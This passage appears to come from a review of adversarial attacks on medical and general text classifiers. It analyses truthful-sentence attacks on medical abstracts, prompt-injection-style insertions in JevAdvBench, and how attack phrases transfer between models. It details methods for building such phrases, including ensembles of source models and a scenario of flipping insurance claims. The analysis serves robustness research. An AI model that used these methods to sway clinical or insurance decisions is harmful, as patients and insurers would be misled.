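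A rewrite can also change the correct answer, because "maybe" having chest pain is not quite the same as having it. The physicians' majority vote differed between the original and rewritten versions in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. Some of these differences are ordinary disagreement between doctors, but they show that it is risky to assume a small change of tone leaves the correct label unchanged.

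Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison without those cases. Across all rewrites and questions, DeepSeek still lost 14.2 points on average and Qwen 13.0, while GPT-4o lost 3.6, Llama 3.5 and MedGemma 1.3. (DeepSeek's reported losses on the three questions average only 10.9 points, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.) The physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had kept only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The models' losses are more informative because the researchers did not select cases by the models' answers.

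Even on the original messages, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often increased this tendency. One patient complained of stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. None of the five models recommended a test or referral for the original message, but all five did after GPT-4o rewrote it to sound more hesitant. The physicians thought neither version called for a test or referral.

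The same kind of rewrite could also have the opposite effect. A cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing, and the physicians wanted an appointment and further tests. GPT-4o's uncertain version added only "some" before "difficulty" and "likely" before "a side effect". Four of the five models then recommended neither an appointment nor tests, while the physicians' recommendation stayed the same.

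Gourabathina and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases are not typical. They still show that a couple of ordinary words, chosen without any search, can flip a decision. Hesitant wording led to more care in one case and less in the other, so it would make a poor universal phrase. This is why a loss of accuracy is weak evidence of how easily one could build such a phrase.

### What triage models rely on

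The five models in that benchmark date from 2024 and 2025. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Language models generated 425 conversations from real emergency records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The tested models had to assign each case one of five levels of urgency. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with larger penalties for larger errors.

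The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given complete structured records, but did much worse on conversations. In a sample of 50 conversations where the models could stop reading at any point, the best model scored 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943.

Srirag and colleagues then deleted or moved parts of the generated conversations. Deleting the first four turns, in which the patient explains why they came, changed the models' agreement scores by 0.02 to 0.21. Deleting later turns barely changed the scores. When the researchers moved the opening turns to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models had read those turns. The complaint itself therefore seems to matter more than where it appears.

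Text added late in a conversation could still have an effect. The score summarises agreement over hundreds of conversations, so individual label changes in both directions could have cancelled out. Another of the paper's measurements suggests that later turns do matter. As the four open models read on, the probability they gave to the correct level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its value after the opening turns. Genuine clinical information was enough to cause this drop. A phrase added near the end of a long conversation might therefore have a smaller margin to overcome than one added near the beginning.

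### Invented findings and free-text answers

In all of these tests the model chooses from a fixed set of labels. A model that writes its answer freely can also treat something false as real and build on it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, studied this error with 300 simulated cases that physicians had validated. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples of invented details, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

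Six language models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. These rates aren't directly comparable with the much smaller losses on exam questions, because a model that explains what a raised serum neurostatin means has made an error even if its diagnosis is right. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one misleading phrase can prompt "a confident yet entirely wrong answer". That fairly describes a made-up explanation, but the rates do not show how often a model would choose a wrong label from a list.

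A one-line caution in the prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, whereas telling models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect on the exam questions. The answer format may explain some of the difference, because a model can write in free text that it does not recognise a test but cannot do so in a multiple-choice answer. The kind of detail probably matters as well, since an unknown test name is easier to question than a true remark about an aunt. The warning that Liu and colleagues gave Jev increased the number of flips, so a developer has to test each warning with the model and type of question it will be used for.

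### How realistic the tests are

Many of these inserted details are contrived. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of how well medical language models handle altered or misleading input, found in a search ending in September 2025. Two physicians judged whether a clinician might plausibly give a model each test's question or task during routine work. They answered yes for 11 studies, no for 19 and partly for three.

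In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, the problem was what the reviewers call intentional misrepresentation, an intent to deceive the model that would not arise in real clinical work. They put both the exam distractors and the invented findings in this category. The problem with an earlier dataset by Gourabathina and colleagues was instead that it changed patients' basic characteristics. Involving experts did not guarantee realism, since only eight of the 19 studies that reported expert involvement had plausible designs.

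These judgments are useful to a hospital that wants to know how a model will behave in ordinary use. They are less useful for judging attacks, because an attacker always intends to deceive. An attack should be judged by whether the added or changed text would look out of place in the record. A note with the patient's gender swapped still describes an ordinary patient, even though no clinician would make the swap to see what happens. A mention of a fish having a heart attack would stand out more than a remark about a relative's low blood sugar, which, as Vishwanath and colleagues point out, could easily enter a record through software that drafts notes from the whole conversation.

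The surrounding documents are often less realistic than the added text. Exam questions and simulated cases are short and tidy, and usually contain enough information to settle the answer. A hospital record may be thousands of words long and already contain copied paragraphs, old diagnoses and contradictory findings. One more irrelevant sentence might have little effect there, or it might flip the label more easily because the existing clutter has already reduced the correct label's margin. Testing the same sentences in real discharge summaries would help show which is more common.

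## One truthful sentence added to a medical abstract

A true, relevant statement is harder to dismiss than the irrelevant sentences in the exam questions or the invented findings. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues suggested that someone could mislead a billing model with words that are each truthful, but they didn't test it. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, tested a similar idea on abstracts of medical papers, not on patient records.

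In the one-relation attack, a language model writes a sentence using only what the abstract reports. The researchers insert it into the abstract and ask another model a research question about the study. Each abstract gets its own sentence, so none is a universal phrase.

### The unstated step in a medical finding

The abstracts come from *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), a collection of papers whose titles are questions. Two candidates for a medical degree labelled 1,000 of the papers "yes", "no" or "maybe". A model receives the title and the abstract without its conclusion, about 239 words on average. In one example, the question is whether statins taken before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. In that study, 16% of the patients on statins developed it, compared with 33% of the others, and the correct label is "yes".

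Hu and colleagues say their input was the complete abstract, but they probably left out the conclusion too. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered only 735 of the 1,000 questions (73.5%) correctly before any attack. That is closer to the 78% that one of Jin and colleagues' annotators reached without the conclusions than to the 90% that the other reached with them.

The two percentages in the statin study show that statins made the difference only if the two groups of patients were otherwise similar. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called an assumption that links evidence to a conclusion a warrant, and authors often leave it unstated. An attacker can cast doubt on the warrant without changing the evidence or asserting the opposite conclusion.

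Hu and colleagues don't print any of their medical sentences, so the example here is invented. For the statin abstract, their instructions might produce a sentence like "All the patients had surgery at one hospital, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the lower rate." The first half restates a fact from the abstract, and the second half is a standard caution about studies of this kind.

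They do print a sentence from a parallel experiment on computer code. Luna had correctly judged a function vulnerable because text from a log could inject commands into a web page. The added sentence was a true statement that a different operation stays within its allotted memory. Luna then called the function safe, with a reported confidence of 0.98. The sentence has nothing to do with the real flaw, so the correct answer clearly hasn't changed. The medical flips are harder to judge because a limitation of a study bears on its conclusion.

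### How the attack builds its sentence

Luna does the attacker's work in every experiment, in five stages.

1. **Reconstruct the warrants.** Luna lists the claims that the abstract supports. For each one it records the supporting sentences, the strength of the backing, any limitations visible in the abstract, and whether the claim decides the answer.
2. **Choose one.** A formula favours a warrant that decides the answer and already looks open to doubt.
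3. **Write qualifications.** Luna receives the correct answer and the chosen warrant, and writes up to ten candidate sentences. Each must be true given the abstract but suggest a different answer, without stating it. The prompts rotate through kinds of doubt, such as imprecise results, confounding (another factor that explains the difference) and the gap between association and causation.
4. **Check the wording.** A program flags names and numbers that don't occur in the abstract.
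5. **Select one sentence.** In query mode, the attack tries the candidates on the target model in order and stops at the first that flips the answer. In zero-query mode, Luna rates how misleading each candidate is and picks one itself.

For medical abstracts, the formula in the second stage reduces to

score = ½ × L × D

where L is 1 if the claim decides the answer and 0.4 if it doesn't. D measures how open to doubt the warrant is:

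D = ½ × min(1, 0.34 × number of limitations) + ½ × b

with b equal to 1 for weak backing, ½ for moderate and 0 for strong. Suppose the decisive warrant has two visible limitations and moderate backing. Its D is 0.34 + 0.25 = 0.59, and its score is about 0.30. A side finding with three limitations and weak backing has a D of 1 but a score of only 0.20, so the attack targets the decisive warrant. (The full formula also includes Luna's uncertainty about the answer. This is zero in the medical runs because Luna answered each question only once.)

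The fourth stage is weak because a false sentence made entirely of words from the abstract would pass, and because the attack tries flagged candidates anyway in query mode.

The chosen sentence goes directly after the evidence it qualifies. It is numbered like every other sentence in the abstract, and nothing marks it as an addition. An attacker would therefore need a way to add text to the evidence, perhaps by supplying material to software that gathers findings from several sources. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, *Lying with Truths* (2026), also used true statements, but it needed several of them in a planned order.

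### The threshold for a reversal

Hu and colleagues also derive when weakening a single warrant can flip an answer. They assume that the target model's score for each answer is a sum of contributions from the warrants, much as a bag-of-words model adds up the weights of words. If a sentence weakens one warrant by a fraction t, the correct answer's margin over a rival becomes

γ − d × t

where γ is the margin before the attack and d is the warrant's contribution to that margin. The answer flips once t exceeds γ ÷ d. A truthful sentence can weaken a warrant only so far, and if η is the largest feasible weakening, a flip is possible only when d × η is greater than γ.

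Take a margin of 0.4, a contribution of 0.7 and a maximum weakening of 0.8.

| Weakening of the warrant | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 − 0.7 × 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.57 | 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.57 | about 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.8 | −0.16 |

The answer flips once the attacker weakens the warrant by slightly more than 0.57. With an initial margin of 0.6, even the strongest feasible sentence would leave a margin of 0.04, so the attacker would also have to weaken a second warrant. If that warrant contributed 0.2 and could also be weakened by 0.8, the margin would fall by another 0.16 and the answer would flip.

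Real models don't just add up contributions, so the paper extends the result to scores that change nonlinearly. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of weakening, the margin falls by at least d × t − ½ × M × t². In the first example, with M at 0.3 and t at 0.8, the guaranteed fall is 0.46, which is still enough to flip the answer. With M at 0.6, it is 0.37, so the answer may not flip.

Hu and colleagues don't measure or estimate γ, d or η for any model, and they assume that the warrants Luna reconstructs correspond to something in the target's scoring. The threshold explains why an attacker would look for a decisive warrant that is easy to doubt, but it can't predict which abstracts' classifications will flip.

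### Results on medical questions

The targets were ten open-weight models and eight proprietary models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 families. The table gives the average ASR in query mode by the number of candidate sentences tried. Each altered abstract contained only one candidate sentence.

| Sentences tried | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 25.8% |
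| 3 | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 57.8% | 66.8% |

With ten sentences per item, the rates on computer code were 51.9% for proprietary models and 93.1% for open-weight models. The paper's abstract reports 54.9% and 80.0%, which are averages across code and medical text, so the open-weight figure overstates how well the attack works on medical text.

Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.1 changed 52% of its correct medical answers, compared with 57% for each of its two smaller versions. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, the rate was 94% at 7 billion parameters, 71% at 14 billion and 77% at 32 billion.

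In zero-query mode, Hu and colleagues used the same sentence for a given abstract on every target. The ASR ranged from 26.8% to 56.7% across the ten models they report. Even the lowest rate is above the average for the first candidate in query mode, so Luna seems able to predict which sentence will mislead another model. The comparison is rough because the two modes used separately written candidates. Luna works only from the abstract and the correct answer, without another model's scores, so the sentences may carry over because language models draw similar conclusions from the same evidence.

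Models trained to reason at length before answering were easier to flip than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1's ASR was higher than that of the same-sized Qwen2.5 by 25 points at 7 billion parameters, 21 at 14 billion and 28 at 32 billion. The reasoning versions of Phi-4-mini and Phi-4 had ASRs 22 and 5 points higher than the ordinary versions. In four of the five pairs, the reasoning model answered more of the unaltered questions correctly.

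The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, because their developers trained them differently. The two Phi-4 versions were almost equal after one sentence, at 23.5% for the ordinary model and 23.2% for the reasoning model, and a gap appeared only with further attempts. Hu and colleagues infer that a wider range of sentences can mislead the reasoning model, but the pattern could also arise if its answers vary more from run to run. Reasoning doesn't make models less robust in general, since the proprietary reasoning models were the most robust in the exam-question test.

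Luna's confidence in its wrong answers averaged 0.94 and was at least 0.8 for every flipped item. GPT-5.4-nano reached 0.8 on only 10% of its flipped items. These figures overstate how confident a typical wrong answer was, because the researchers recorded the most confident error among the ten attempts on each medical item.

### Matched controls

To test whether the choice of warrant matters, the researchers compared the attack with two alternatives on the same 100 medical questions. The first added the same kind of qualification, but about a warrant that doesn't decide the answer. The second restated a detail of the decisive evidence without casting doubt on it. Luna wrote all the sentences and was also the target.

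| Added sentence | ASR, average per sentence | ASR, best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the decisive warrant | 35.7% | 55% |
| Doubt about another warrant | 15.3% | 27% |
| Neutral restatement | 4.7% | 11% |

Doubt about the decisive warrant flipped 46 questions that the neutral restatement didn't, while the reverse happened for only two. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On code, the counts were 19 and 10, a difference that chance could explain.

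Most of the earlier studies lacked a control like the neutral restatement, which shows that the content of the sentence matters much more than the presence of extra text. But the same pattern would appear if the target were weighing evidence sensibly, because a competent reader should also react more strongly to doubt about the decisive step than to doubt about a side finding or to a repeated fact. The controls therefore support the account of how the attack works, but they don't show that the new answers are wrong.

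### Ten chances to go wrong

A best-of-10 rate counts an item as flipped if any of ten answers is wrong, so it includes some items that would have flipped even without the added sentence.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives a rough idea of this variation on school mathematics problems. The researchers ran each model twice with identical settings, with the model always choosing the most probable next word, and 1.2% to 2.3% of the outcomes changed. About half of the changes were from right to wrong. If a correct answer has a 1% chance of going wrong on each repeat, it has at most about a 10% chance of going wrong at least once in ten repeats.

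The variation was probably larger in the medical test because questions that allow "maybe" are less clear-cut than arithmetic. Hu and colleagues also ran several open-weight models at a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness to the choice of words.

The neutral restatements give a better estimate for Luna, because their 4.7% includes both random variation and the effect of adding any sentence. If every abstract were equally unstable, ten attempts at that rate would flip 38% of them. If the same few unstable abstracts accounted for nearly all the changes, the figure would stay close to the 11% found with three attempts. Luna's best-of-10 rate was 59.6%, so noise and extra text could account for between about a fifth and nearly two thirds of it. The best-of-three comparison is more convincing, since 55% is five times the 11% for neutral restatements.

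Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the best-of-10 rates include the variation that their settings permit. They point out that the attack and its controls used the same questions, target and number of attempts, so the difference between their results is informative. That is a good defense of the controlled test, but it doesn't correct the headline rates for the other 17 models.

They report no repeat runs of the unaltered abstracts or of the successful attacks. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, ran both checks on a related attack against Jev, the typed decision model. Their attack uses general text and adds comments that argue for a wrong answer without adding facts. Repeating the question once with no added text changed 1.4% of Jev's correct decisions, whereas the attack changed 34.7%. Wang and colleagues then queried each of the 75 successful cases five more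 times, and Jev answered wrongly every time in 72 of them.

### Invented facts and failed detection

The attack is meant to add only true statements, but Luna's sentences were not always true. Hu and colleagues gave a separate run of Luna each successful medical sentence from its query-mode attack, along with the original abstract, and asked whether the abstract supported the sentence. Luna labeled 52 of 438 sentences (11.9%) unsupported. In zero-query mode, where the check also covered sentences that hadn't flipped a classification, it labeled 84 of 999 (8.4%) unsupported. Counting only the supported sentences would lower Luna's best-of-10 rate from 59.6% to 52.5%.

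The true share of unsupported sentences could be higher, because the same model wrote and judged the sentences and may miss its own mistakes. The instructions also allow the judge to accept reasonable interpretations of the abstract as well as explicit facts.

In a stricter check by Wang and colleagues, a model that had taken no part in the attack reviewed all 75 successes and passed 65. Two graduate students then examined a random sample of 30 and never both found a new fact in the same one. In JevOut, a competing attack that allows new facts, 99 of 125 successes contained them. A success rate for supposedly truthful additions therefore means little until someone has checked that they are truthful.

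In a second test, Luna read the altered abstracts without a warning and had to identify any sentence that looked inconsistent with the rest. It found the added sentence in 33 of the 438 successful cases. It also flagged a sentence in the unaltered versions of 112 of those abstracts. The low detection rate is not strong evidence that the added sentences are hard to detect, because Luna's instructions were to disregard the quality of the study and the completeness of the reporting. Most of the added sentences concern weaknesses of this kind, so Luna had little reason to flag them.

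Wang and colleagues' defence is to ask the model the question again without any text from outsiders and keep that answer. This blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev. But it depends on outside text being labelled correctly, so it would fail against a sentence inserted unmarked into an abstract.

### Debate between three models

Hu and colleagues also tested whether three models, Luna, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, could correct one another. They used only abstracts that all three had judged correctly before the attack and on which the added sentence had flipped Luna's answer.

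Each model answered the altered question alone, then read the other two models' answers and reasons and answered again. The majority decided the team's answer. For medical questions, the researchers selected 149 cases in which the team was right before the discussion and 149 in which it was wrong. The discussion changed the team's answer from right to wrong in 40 cases and from wrong to right in only 8, so the error rate rose from 50% to 60.7%.

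The 50% starting point comes from the selection, so it doesn't show how often such a team would err in practice. The researchers also had no comparison group of models that answered twice without reading one another's reasons, so some of the 40 new errors may come from reconsidering a doubtful sentence, or from answering again, rather than from persuasion by the other models. Since all three models had read the same added sentence, their agreement added no independent evidence.

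### Does a valid limitation change the correct answer?

All these rates count a changed answer as an error. Hu and colleagues justify this by arguing that if the abstract already implies the added sentence, the sentence adds no new information. The same conclusions follow from the abstract with or without it, so the correct answer stays the same.

That is true of a sentence that strictly follows from the abstract, such as "All the patients had surgery at one hospital." But "other differences between the groups may have contributed" rests on general knowledge about medical studies, and the support check accepts such interpretations. Placement also matters, because a reader who finds a warning among the results will assume that the study's authors thought it important. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling each comment as external.

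Jin and colleagues' labelling rules mostly support Hu and colleagues. The annotators chose "yes" when an outcome differed significantly between the treated and untreated groups, even though no treatment helps every patient. They chose "maybe" mainly when the paper described the answer as true under some conditions and false under others. Under these rules, the statin question is still labelled "yes" after a remark about the single hospital is added.

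But the target models didn't receive those rules. They were instructed to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" from the evidence and to report their confidence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, most such questions could be answered "maybe", and they adopted their rules to avoid this. A model that changes from "yes" to "maybe" after reading about a possible confounder may just be applying a stricter standard than the annotators did.

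The medical ASR counts that change the same as one from "yes" to "no". A change to "no" is much better evidence of a mistake, because doubts about whether the groups were comparable don't show that statins are ineffective. Separate rates for the two kinds of change would make the results much easier to interpret.

Nobody relabelled the altered abstracts. Luna judged whether the abstracts supported the added sentences, not whether the sentences changed the correct answers. The original labels are also uncertain, because the annotator who worked without the conclusions disagreed with the final label on 22% of the test questions. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by attacking only questions that the target had answered correctly, but the target may have answered borderline questions correctly by only a very small margin.

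*Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* reports a randomised trial with a large international sample of clinicians. Adding the section made no difference to how the clinicians interpreted the results. This suggests that doctors often keep their conclusion after reading a valid limitation, as Hu and colleagues assume. However, the reviews were of good quality, nobody had chosen the limitations to change the reader's mind, and the clinicians' confidence in the results was low to begin with.

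Hu and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a true limitation can qualify a finding while the abstract as a whole still supports the same answer. They describe strict implication as an ideal the sentence writer aims for, and accept that the support rates reflect one judge's decisions under one prompt. They also suggest a defence that would compare the competing conclusions after each new statement, so that it could accept legitimate changes. Such a defence is needed only if truthful qualifications sometimes justify a different answer. Until clinicians have labelled the altered abstracts, the medical ASRs are best read as upper limits on the share of answers that the attack made wrong.

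## How often phrases built on one model fool another

Apart from the tests of Luna's truthful sentences on medical abstracts, nearly all measurements of transfer between models come from general text. The rates measured there range from a few per cent to over 90%, partly because the models and attacks differ and partly because researchers count transfer differently.

### Running a transfer experiment

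The experimenter builds the attack texts on the source model and tries them unchanged on each target, counting only texts that the target classified correctly before the attack. Repeating this with every model as the source gives a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each source and a column for each target.

Suppose two models both classify the same 1,000 notes correctly. A universal phrase built on the first model flips that model's label on 400 of the notes. The same phrase flips the second model's label on 200 notes, 160 of which are among the 400.

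| Notes counted | Number of notes | Flipped on the target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Notes that fooled the source | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Notes that did not fool the source | 600 | 40 | 7% |

A doctor's office that uses the phrase to change an insurer's decision on one particular claim has a 20% chance of succeeding. If the office can choose among its claims, it could first test the phrase on its own model and submit only the claims whose classification changes, which raises the chance to 40%.

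Errors that the target model makes without the phrase can also inflate the transfer rate. If the model mislabels 10% of unaltered texts and the experimenter leaves those texts in the test set, even a phrase with no effect will seem to transfer about 10% of the time.

In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) measured transfer on every altered text, including those that had failed to fool the source model. Their attack replaces about 10% of a text's words with near-synonyms. On Yelp reviews, it lowered the source model's accuracy by 44 to 62 points. The same texts lowered the accuracy of three other models, ranging from a bag-of-words model to a deep convolutional network, by only 4 to 14 points. Random word swaps lowered no model's accuracy by more than 2 points, so most of this transfer comes from the attack's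 choice of words.

### Sixty-three text classifiers compared

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021) varied one feature of a model at a time to see which affects transfer most. They trained 63 classifiers on film-review sentences and on news stories. Sixty were convolutional networks or LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text in order and keep a summary of what they have read so far). These differed in their number of layers and in whether they read words, characters or both. The word-reading models also differed in whether their word vectors were initially random or pretrained on other text. The other three classifiers were BERT and its variants RoBERTa and ALBERT, which read pieces of words.

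Both attacks in the study replace words with dictionary synonyms. One, PWWS, swaps words one after another, and the other uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate sets of swaps. For each source model, Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts and drew 500 that had fooled it. Their transfer rate is the share of those 500 that the target misclassifies, including texts that it would have misclassified without an attack.

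The table shows the rates for PWWS on news stories, averaged over all pairs of models of each design.

| Source | LSTM | Two-way LSTM | Convolutional | BERT-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45% | 39% | 35% | 19% |
| Two-way LSTM | 39% | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 34% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| BERT-type | 36% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

Older designs misclassified more than a third of the texts built on BERT-type models, while BERT-type models misclassified less than a fifth of the texts built on older designs. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design would therefore do better to build texts on a BERT-type model.

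These rates are much higher than the losses that Kuleshov and colleagues measured, and the choice of texts explains only part of the gap. In their test, texts built on the LSTM lowered its accuracy by 62 points and a convolutional network's by 9. Even if all 9 points came from texts that had fooled the LSTM, only about 15% of the texts that fooled the LSTM would also have fooled the convolutional network, compared with the 35% in this table.

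Some models are easier to fool than others, whichever model the texts were built on, so Yuan and colleagues also measured a base rate for each target. They trained a twin of the target with different random starting weights, attacked the twin, and tested the resulting texts on the target. If texts built on its twin fool model A 90% of the time and texts built on model C fool it 70% of the time, switching the source to C lowers the success rate by 20 points. If the figures for model B are 60% and 50%, the switch lowers the rate by only 10 points, although C's texts fool B less often than they fool A.

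With PWWS, changing how the source model split up its text reduced transfer by 29 points on both collections. Changing the architecture reduced it by 15 to 20 points, changing the word vectors by 9 to 11, and changing the number of layers by 5 to 7. The order was the same with the genetic attack, but the gaps ranged from only 1 to 5 points, so how much these features matter depends heavily on the attack.

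The effect of tokenisation (how a model splits up text) is clearest in the models that process text as single characters. Texts built on word-based models fooled other word-based models 39% to 49% of the time, but character-based ones only 21% or 22%. Part of the overall 29-point effect may come from pretraining instead, because every model that used both words and characters also used ELMo, a network pretrained on a large body of text.

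### Choosing several source models

Attacking several source models at once produced texts that transferred better. Yuan and colleagues averaged the models' scores and looked for word swaps that fooled the average. To decide which models to combine, they gave each possible set S the score

f(S) = the average, over all targets t, of the highest r(s, t) for any source s in S

where r(s, t) is the transfer rate from s to t under whichever of the two attacks transfers less well. A model never counts as a source for itself.

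Suppose phrases from source A fool two targets 40% and 10% of the time, and phrases from source B fool them 20% and 30% of the time. Each source averages 25% alone. Using the better source for each target raises the average to (40 + 30) ÷ 2 = 35%.

A genetic search looks for the best set of models to build attacks on. It starts from random sets, merges two that score well, draws a new set of the right size from the merged models, and sometimes swaps one model for another from the pool. In most cases, attacks built on the resulting sets transferred better than those built on sets a senior researcher had picked, especially when the sets were small. Using more than six models improved transfer little. One six-model set for the news stories combined three recurrent networks, two convolutional networks and RoBERTa.

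Yuan and colleagues then used a six-model set to write general word replacement rules, such as changing "brilliant" to "brainy" in a positive review. Applying these rules requires no queries to the target model. With up to 30% of the words changed, the rules had an average ASR of 69% on news stories across the 63 models. PWWS, which attacks each model directly, also averaged 69% but needed about 176 queries per text. Both had an ASR of 33% on BERT.

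The 63 models include the six used to produce the rules, which raises the average slightly. In a separate test on sentence pairs, the rules fooled three models that weren't used to produce them 68% to 74% of the time, about as often as TextFooler did with queries. A larger doubt is whether the altered texts kept their labels, since the study reports no human check of this. One rule changes "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews, which makes the opinion worse.

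### Added phrases tested on other models

Replacement attacks damage the evidence for the correct label, so their transfer rates may not apply to adversarial phrases. Wallace and colleagues tested phrases directly. For their sentence-pair task, they searched for single words by averaging the gradients of two source models, then tried the words on a third model that had the same architecture as one of the sources but used ELMo vectors.

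On entailment pairs, the five best words lowered accuracy by an average of 89 points on each source and 90 on the third model. This is weak evidence of transfer, because a randomly sampled word like "zombie" can lower accuracy nearly as much. Contradiction pairs are a better test, since putting "joyously" in front of a sentence doesn't stop it from contradicting another. On those pairs, the words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 and 18 points on the sources and 19 on the third model. The effect carried over fully to the third model, but it was small on the sources too.

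Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer a question by picking words out of a paragraph. This isn't classification, and the attack succeeds only if the model returns the exact answer the attacker planted. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, phrases built on one model succeeded 46% of the time on that model and an average of 15% of the time on three others. When the researchers built phrases on that model together with a second one that differed only in its random starting weights, success on the original model fell to 39%, but success on the other three rose to 21%. The search on a single model had evidently relied in part on quirks of that model.

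All of these models were trained on the same data as the source model. An attacker targeting an insurer's model would probably not have that data. Song and colleagues tested their more fluent phrases both with and without shared data. Phrases built on an LSTM lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on the same film reviews by 14 to 51 points. They lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different collection of film reviews by 18 to 34 points. A phrase can therefore transfer without shared training data, at least when both models learned the same task from similar texts.

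The same team's phrases worked well against a BERT classifier, even though BERT had best resisted synonym swaps transferred from other models. The suffix that Soor and colleagues built on Qwen lowered the accuracy of two other small language models by about as much, on average, as it lowered Qwen's.

### Which architectures a short phrase fools

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, compared three architectures using three-word universal phrases placed at the start of the text. The third architecture used self-attention, the mechanism that BERT-type models use to relate words to one another, but had only one layer of it. The table shows how often phrases found by Wallace and colleagues' method made each network classify a film review as negative. As in their original work, the search could not use sentiment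 words.

| Network | Word vectors learned from scratch | GloVe vectors | fastText vectors | BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53% | 43% | 85% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Self-attention | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Li and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks and LSTMs are more vulnerable than self-attention networks. That is true in the first column, and the difference is larger on their two other collections. On news stories, the rate was 100% for the convolutional network, 30% for the LSTM and 2% for the self-attention network. But with GloVe or fastText vectors, the self-attention network loses all its resistance on film reviews. The rates also include reviews that a network had misclassified as negative before the attack, so they are somewhat too high.

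Li and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a phrase's success rate on the target model by the success rate of a phrase built on that model. If a phrase built on another model flips 6% of texts and one built on the target flips 14%, the score is about 0.4. This ratio adjusts for targets that are harder to fool, but it can make a small effect look large. One phrase scored 1.56 on the self-attention network with BERT vectors but flipped only about a quarter of the reviews.

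On Yelp reviews, sharing word vectors made a large difference. A phrase built on an LSTM with fastText vectors scored 0.80 and 0.42 on two other architectures with the same vectors, but no more than 0.20 on any network with GloVe vectors. Sharing vectors mattered much less on the film-review sentences, where the equivalent phrase scored 0.70 to 1.00 on the GloVe networks. Li and colleagues also kept the pretrained vectors fixed during training, so models that shared vectors represented every word identically. This would tend to help a phrase transfer, and developers who fine-tune the vectors might see less transfer.

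### Attacks found on Jev and tried on open decision models

Within weeks of Jev's release, other developers published open typed decision models. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attacks built on Jev also fool eight of these models. The benchmark has 862 questions on tasks such as customer support and content moderation. For most of the twelve attack methods, a language model proposed 24 edits at a time and used Jev's answers to improve them. The researchers kept the 5,586 edits that passed a review confirming that the correct answer had not changed, then tested each one on the open models without further modification.

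The attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions and 34.0% to 51.7% of the open models' correct decisions. These rates avoid both counting problems described earlier, because they cover only questions that the target had answered correctly and include attacks that had failed on Jev. But they combine very different methods, some of which change the developer's answer options and not the document. The table shows seven methods that change the document.

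| Change to the document | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Alters characters inside words | 24% | 7–13% |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 9% | 3–10% |
| Rephrases a sentence | 8% | 5–14% |
| Inserts irrelevant background | 67% | 48–87% |
| Inserts someone's opinion about the answer | 58% | 54–91% |
| Inserts a flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77% | 55–96% |
| Inserts a command to give a wrong answer | 92% | 53–90% |

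Inserted text did far more damage than replaced text on every model, and in several cases it worked better on a target model than on Jev. Of the inserted texts, the irrelevant background is most like an adversarial phrase in a patient's note, because it neither gives an order nor openly argues for an answer.

Each insertion was made for a single question, so none is universal. The tests also had no control with neutral text, so the open models might have changed some answers after almost any insertion. On a sample of questions, the language model's first proposals flipped 13% of Jev's decisions, and the insertions produced by the full search flipped 43%. The same comparison on the open models would show how much of the effect on them depends on the search against Jev.

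The reference answers are another weakness, because 586 of the 862 are answers that Jev gave consistently over ten runs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues had three language-model agents check those 586, and the agents agreed with nearly all of them. Language models also reviewed the altered texts.

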